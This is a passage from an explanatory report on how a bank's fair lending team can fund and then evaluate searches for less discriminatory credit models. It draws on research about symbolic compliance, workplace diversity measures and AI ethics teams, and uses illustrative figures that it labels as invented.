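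The study doesn't show that piggybacking gets anyone a budget, because adding questions to a form costs almost nothing. A bank's fair lending review is already mandatory, so the bank's team needs to piggyback only the expensive part, the search for an alternative.

The best opportunity is probably the next time the bank rebuilds the model. The modelers will be training many candidates anyway, and the fair lending team can score them on fairness without showing anybody in the first line an applicant's race. Suppose this covers $0.5 million of the team's $0.9 million in costs for the year. The request falls from $2.1 million to $1.6 million:

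Break-even chance = $1.6 million ÷ $20 million = 8%

The team estimated that the alternative would reduce the yearly chance of a costly violation from 12 percent to 4 percent. Under these invented figures, the expected savings now roughly cover the cost of the request.

A rebuild also changes what the executive has to give up. Suppose the current model's accuracy, measured by KS, has drifted from 0.50 down to 0.475. The best new candidate scores 0.50 and a fairer one scores 0.49. Choosing the fairer one would mean accepting a smaller improvement, which is easier than replacing a working model with a less accurate one. The team still has to tell the executive about the 0.50 model, because leaving it out would hide how much accuracy the bank gives up for fairness.

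If the bank postpones the rebuild, however, it will probably postpone the search too, and the team will have given the executive a respectable reason to wait. When a model already shows a large disparity, the team should ask for a date after which the search will go ahead with or without the rebuild.

If the team raises the search while the modelers are still planning, it can also ask them to keep several candidate models instead of one. Once a model is finished, the business has paid for it and announced a launch date, so the request looks like a delay.

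### Matching the choices to the executive

The team can often tell what an executive cares about from their last refusal. An executive who asked what the change would do to this year's profit is probably cost-minded. One who asked whether other banks do this, or what the examiners would think, is more worried about risk. If the team has no record of a refusal, it can ask a colleague who regularly presents to the executive. The successful sellers at the hospital had this kind of knowledge.

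Real executives are mixtures, and no study has tested these combinations at a lender, so the table gives starting points:

| Executive | Argument to lead with | Who makes it | When | Evidence | Rests on inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-minded | The net cost of a search as part of a rebuild, with the weak estimates labeled | The head of modeling, with the fair lending head | While the bank is planning the rebuild | Economic wording won in the experiment by Mayer and colleagues; employees in the study by Deng, Yildirim and colleagues attached fairness questions to an existing process | Partly: nobody tested the speaker, and the process was a form rather than a budget |
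| Values-minded | The gap between a commitment the executive has made and what the model does | A senior colleague who shares the commitment, with the fair lending head | When the executive is setting goals for the product | Moral wording that fit the company's values did best in surveys by Mayer and colleagues | Partly: the speaker and the timing are guesses |
| Risk-averse | The specific legal duty, the chance of a check and the record the bank would have to show | The bank's lawyer, with the fair lending head | Before modelers start building, or well ahead of a scheduled examination | Engineers interviewed by Yan and colleagues found early, clear legal advice easiest to follow; lenders told Black and colleagues that examinations drove their work | Yes: no study here compared legal wording with the alternatives |

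## Telling whether the money changes anything

Suppose one of these arguments works, and the executive gives the fair lending team $0.9 million a year to search for less discriminatory models. A year later the team has hired analysts, tested more models and filed longer reports, but the bank may still be approving only 42 percent of its Black home equity applicants, because the business can refuse to use any model the team finds. The reports may even make the lack of change easier to overlook, since they show that the bank is doing something.

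### Symbolic compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar, spent decades studying how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. She described symbolic compliance, in which employers create policies, offices and documents that signal obedience to a law without changing their decisions much.

In Edelman's account, the process starts with a vague law. The Act banned employment discrimination but never clearly defined it, so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains. They created visible structures, such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which spread from one employer to the next. Employers' lawyers then cited these structures in court as evidence of fairness, and judges increasingly accepted them. Edelman (2016) calls this the endogeneity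 of law, meaning that the organizations a law regulates end up shaping what it requires.

Once courts accept a policy as evidence of compliance, a company has little legal reason to find out whether the policy works. The sociologist Frank Dobbin writes in *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, a review of Edelman's book, that what sustains such measures is "not evidence that they work, but evidence that they work in court".

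*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) tested the last step on 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Law students read each opinion and counted how often the judge treated a policy or procedure as a sign of fairness without seriously asking whether it was adequate. In one case, a company's policy required an employee to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing. The judge acknowledged the flaw but still ruled for the company, because "any reasonable policy will do".

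Employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred in this way. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) had already found that deference grew more common over time in the same set of opinions. However, a judge who already favored the employer might mention its policies just to support the ruling. The researchers accounted for judges' politics and the type of claim, but they couldn't fully measure the strength of each employee's evidence.

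Edelman's account probably fits lending less well than employment. Only 13 percent of the cases involved disparate impact, and most depended on whether an employer had meant to discriminate, which a judge can't observe directly. In lending, an examiner can ask a bank for its adverse impact ratio (AIR). But federal examiners are now asking less often, so judges may have to decide more of these questions, and they will see whatever documents the bank has prepared.

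### Documents written for the examiner

Lenders have their own version of symbolic compliance, which Black and colleagues call defensive documentation. A team justifies its current model to a regulator instead of seriously looking for a better one. Some institutions were comfortable defending a disparity by citing a forecast of lost profit or calling their practice standard in the industry.

A search for a less discriminatory algorithm (LDA) can serve the same purpose. One engineer said that many institutions want "a credible performance of doing the LDA search" to satisfy the regulator. A bank could remove one input at a time from a complex model, find no good alternative and file the result. It could truthfully say that it had searched, even though the search had little chance of finding anything.

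Firms can fairly reply that regulators asked for the paperwork. One lawyer said regulators expected the firm to search for alternatives and document the searches, and that good records let the firm "show we've done our homework". Black and colleagues agree that examiners have looked for this kind of justification in the past. The law also lets a lender keep a disparity it can justify, so the justification has to be written down.

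Wanting to impress a regulator can even lead a firm to search thoroughly for a better model. The engineer whose firm tried many combinations of inputs and settings said this "fulfills our need to show that we could not have done any better". The motive was partly defensive, but the search could still have found a fairer model.

Before a search starts, it is more useful to ask what result would make the bank switch than to ask about motive. The search can affect the decision if the executive can name a result, such as "an AIR above 0.80 at a cost of less than $1 million a year". If nobody will name one, the bank is probably paying for a document that won't affect its decision.

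### Which measures were followed by change

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, found that some offices and policies are effective, although Edelman's work could give the impression that they never achieve much. They followed 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002, using employers' annual reports to the government on the race and sex of their staff. They also surveyed each workplace about when it had adopted seven kinds of diversity measure.

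The researchers compared each workplace with itself before and after it adopted a measure, allowing for national trends and for changes in things like its size and local labor force. The table gives their estimates of how each measure changed the share of managers from each group, in percent:

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | 13.2 → 14.2 | 1.7 → 1.7 | 2.4 → 2.5 |
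| Diversity committee | 23.0 → 26.2 | 1.4 → 1.8 | 2.0 → 2.2 |
| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7 → 17.1 | 1.4 → 1.6 | 2.1 → 2.4 |
| Diversity training | 19.4 → 19.4 | 1.7 → 1.6 | 2.2 → 2.3 |
| Rating managers on diversity | 16.0 → 16.8 | 1.7 → 1.7 | 2.4 → 2.2 |
| Networking programs | 19.3 → 20.6 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 2.0 → 1.8 |
| Mentoring programs | 21.6 → 21.5 | 1.7 → 2.1 | 2.1 → 2.2 |

Some of the small differences, such as the rise for Black men after diversity training, could be due to chance. Even the best results are modest. A diversity committee raised Black women's share of management by nearly a third, but from only 1.4 percent.

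Plans, committees and full-time staff make somebody responsible for progress. Kalev and colleagues argue that when everyone shares responsibility for diversity but it is nobody's main job, managers neglect it because they have production quotas and financial targets to meet. The other measures also tended to work better in workplaces that had assigned responsibility. But by 2002, 39 percent of the workplaces had diversity training, and only 19 percent had a committee and 11 percent had full-time staff.

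Inspection seemed to matter too. Becoming a federal contractor, which brings a duty to take affirmative action, wasn't by itself followed by gains. But after a government compliance review, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by about 8 percent, as did the odds that a manager was a Black man. This is similar to what lenders said about examinations, but it comes from employment records rather than people's accounts of their own motives.

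Because the study wasn't an experiment, it could make a diversity committee look more effective than it was. For example, a new chief executive who cared about diversity might have set up the committee and also promoted more women. The researchers looked for signs of such changes two or three years before each measure began, and their results held up. The data also don't show whether anyone rose beyond the lowest ranks of management.

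Researchers disagree about how much the structures themselves increase diversity. An earlier study by Edelman and a colleague found that equal opportunity departments didn't increase diversity directly, but did expand recruitment programs, which increased it. Kalev and colleagues accounted for recruitment programs and still found that the structures had an effect. Krieger and colleagues later cited the 2006 results to support a narrower claim, that structures work when they include tangible goals that the company is held accountable for.

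Dobbin, who worked on the 2006 study, was gloomier in his review of Edelman's book. He agreed that many measures do little and that some routinely backfire. These researchers know and build on each other's work, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. *Designing more effective practices for reducing workplace inequality* (2020) reviews a wider set of studies and treats accountability and transparency as one of the four most common kinds of intervention.

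Applying this to a lender takes some guesswork. The bank already has a team responsible for finding disparities, but it may have nobody responsible for reducing them. Federal rules said the person in charge of an affirmative action plan must have "the authority, resources, support of and access to top management". A budget gives the fair lending team resources, but the authority stays with the business. The bank could make the executive in charge of consumer lending responsible for reducing disparities by setting that executive a yearly goal for the AIR.

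A goal may help even if the bank misses it. Kalev and colleagues describe a study of 3,091 federal contractors in which employers' hiring goals had positive effects, although almost no employer met them.

### From a foothold to the product

Little research follows AI fairness teams over time, and Deng and colleagues call for more. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) has the most relevant interviews, conducted in 2023 with 26 people working on AI ethics at eight technology companies.

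These staff established themselves by working on heavily used products, fixing easy problems and responding well in a crisis. They also tried to make one-off favors routine. At one company, ethics staff began by "banging on virtual doors" to ask product teams to join an optional review, which leaders eventually made compulsory. Other teams turned measurements they had developed for one product into tools the whole company could use.

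Getting the company to change a product was much harder. One team added a fairness metric to its company's system for testing product changes, but a participant remarked that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Fixing a problem, unlike measuring it, may delay a launch or remove a feature. One scientist, brought in three months before a major launch, was told "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think", even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

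Ethics staff won some changes. In a dispute over a generative AI product, the product team accepted restrictions on parts of the system but kept the feature it most wanted to sell. Changes tend to succeed when they help a company comply with the law, improve its product or get through a crisis. The researchers call this narrow set of changes "minimum viable ethics". A manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get other work done if it hurt the product.

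Many participants admitted that they knew little about how product teams made final decisions. The study is therefore more reliable on what ethics staff do than on how often products change. It also left out legal and policy teams, whose position is closer to that of a fair lending team.

### What the fear of embarrassment buys

An executive who funds fairness work to keep the bank out of the newspapers mostly needs the bank to look careful. A new office or a published set of principles can achieve that sooner than a new model, so money won by appealing to reputation will probably go toward work that outsiders can see.

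Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews support this. Ethics teams temporarily had more control than usual after a public relations crisis, but companies often chose quick fixes. One participant thought that product teams would choose "band-aid" solutions "9 times out of 10" if responsible AI staff weren't involved. Another company added a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations, and the list broke some of its other systems.

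Dobbin describes something similar in employment, where human resources staff exaggerated the legal risk to get executives to buy compliance measures. The executives spent the money, but many of the measures did little for equal opportunity.

However, a crisis can also lead to lasting work. During a high-risk period, one engineer developed a way to distinguish types of sensitive content, and it grew into a broader project. Companies may also choose quick fixes in a crisis because they have only a few days, whatever their motive. None of these researchers compared budgets won through fear of embarrassment with budgets won in other ways, so the link between that fear and visible work is only a plausible guess based on a few people's accounts.

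A fair lending team can protect itself by asking for a decision along with the money. For example, the executive could agree to accept or refuse any viable alternative within 60 days and to sign a written explanation. An executive who wants only to look careful will probably resist this commitment more than the budget request.

### A before-and-after check

The team should record where things stand before the new money arrives. A year later it can ask:

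- What share of the bank's high-risk models did we test?
- How many viable alternatives did we find, and how many did the bank adopt?
- How much did the AIR change for the same models?
- Who refused each of the other alternatives, and for what reason?
- Did the budget survive the last reorganization, and does it still pay for the same work?

Suppose the bank has 15 high-risk models and doubles its spending. The table compares two ways the next year could go, using invented figures:

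| Indicator | Before | After: decisions change | After: decisions don't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $0.9 million | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
| Models tested | 10 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Models searched for an alternative | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Viable alternatives found | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Viable alternatives adopted | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Average AIR for Black applicants, in the 10 models tested both years | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
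| Refusals with a named executive and a reason | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 4 |
| Budget after a reorganization | No reorganization yet | Kept | Kept |

The two outcomes first differ in the row on adoption. If the bank's annual report includes only the number of models the team tested and searched, the year in which nothing changed will look like a success.

The AIR can mislead as well. In the last column, suppose the five newly tested models have an average AIR of 0.90. The average for all 15 models would then be:

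(10 × 0.78 + 5 × 0.90) ÷ 15 = 0.82

That equals the improvement in the other column, though the bank hasn't changed any lending decisions. This is why the table follows the same 10 models.

The ratio can also rise because the bank approves fewer white applicants. If the home equity model's approval rate for white applicants fell from 60 percent to 50 percent, its AIR would rise from 0.70 to 0.84 even if no more Black applicants got loans. The team should report approval rates alongside the ratio, and later default rates too, since a loan that ends in foreclosure doesn't help the borrower.

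A budget that survives a reorganization is a good sign, because one of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants said that ethics teams' work "can be wiped out overnight". But symbolic work can survive too. When the Reagan administration cut back enforcement in the early 1980s, corporate affirmative action programs survived as diversity programs, a change Kelly and Dobbin examine in *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*. Krieger and colleagues point out that the newer programs could cover things like styles of dress as well as race, which weakened the law's original aims. The bank's team should check what its budget pays for as well as how large it is.

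If spending doubles and outcomes don't move, the team should find the step at which progress stopped. In the last column, the searches found four viable alternatives and executives refused them all, so paying for more searches would probably achieve little. If the only recorded reason is a large loss of profit from one alternative, the executive may have been right to refuse that one, but nobody can tell whether the bank had a reason to refuse the other three. The extra spending has also left a record of these refusals, which a borrower's lawyer could use against the bank.

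The conclusion would be different if the team had searched six models and found nothing. The models might already be about as fair as the bank's accuracy standard allows, the search might have been too weak, or the standard might have been so strict that no alternative could pass. The team could find out which by running a much wider search on one model and listing the alternatives that would pass under a slightly looser standard.

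The AIR may also stay flat after the bank adopts alternative models, perhaps because the new models have been in use for only a few weeks or the mix of applicants has changed. The team can check by running the old and new models on the same recent applications. If the new model would approve more Black applicants than the old one, the switch helped.

If executives refuse every viable alternative for a second year without giving reasons, the team should consider asking for less money. It could offer to give up part of the search budget in exchange for a rule requiring a more senior executive to sign each refusal.
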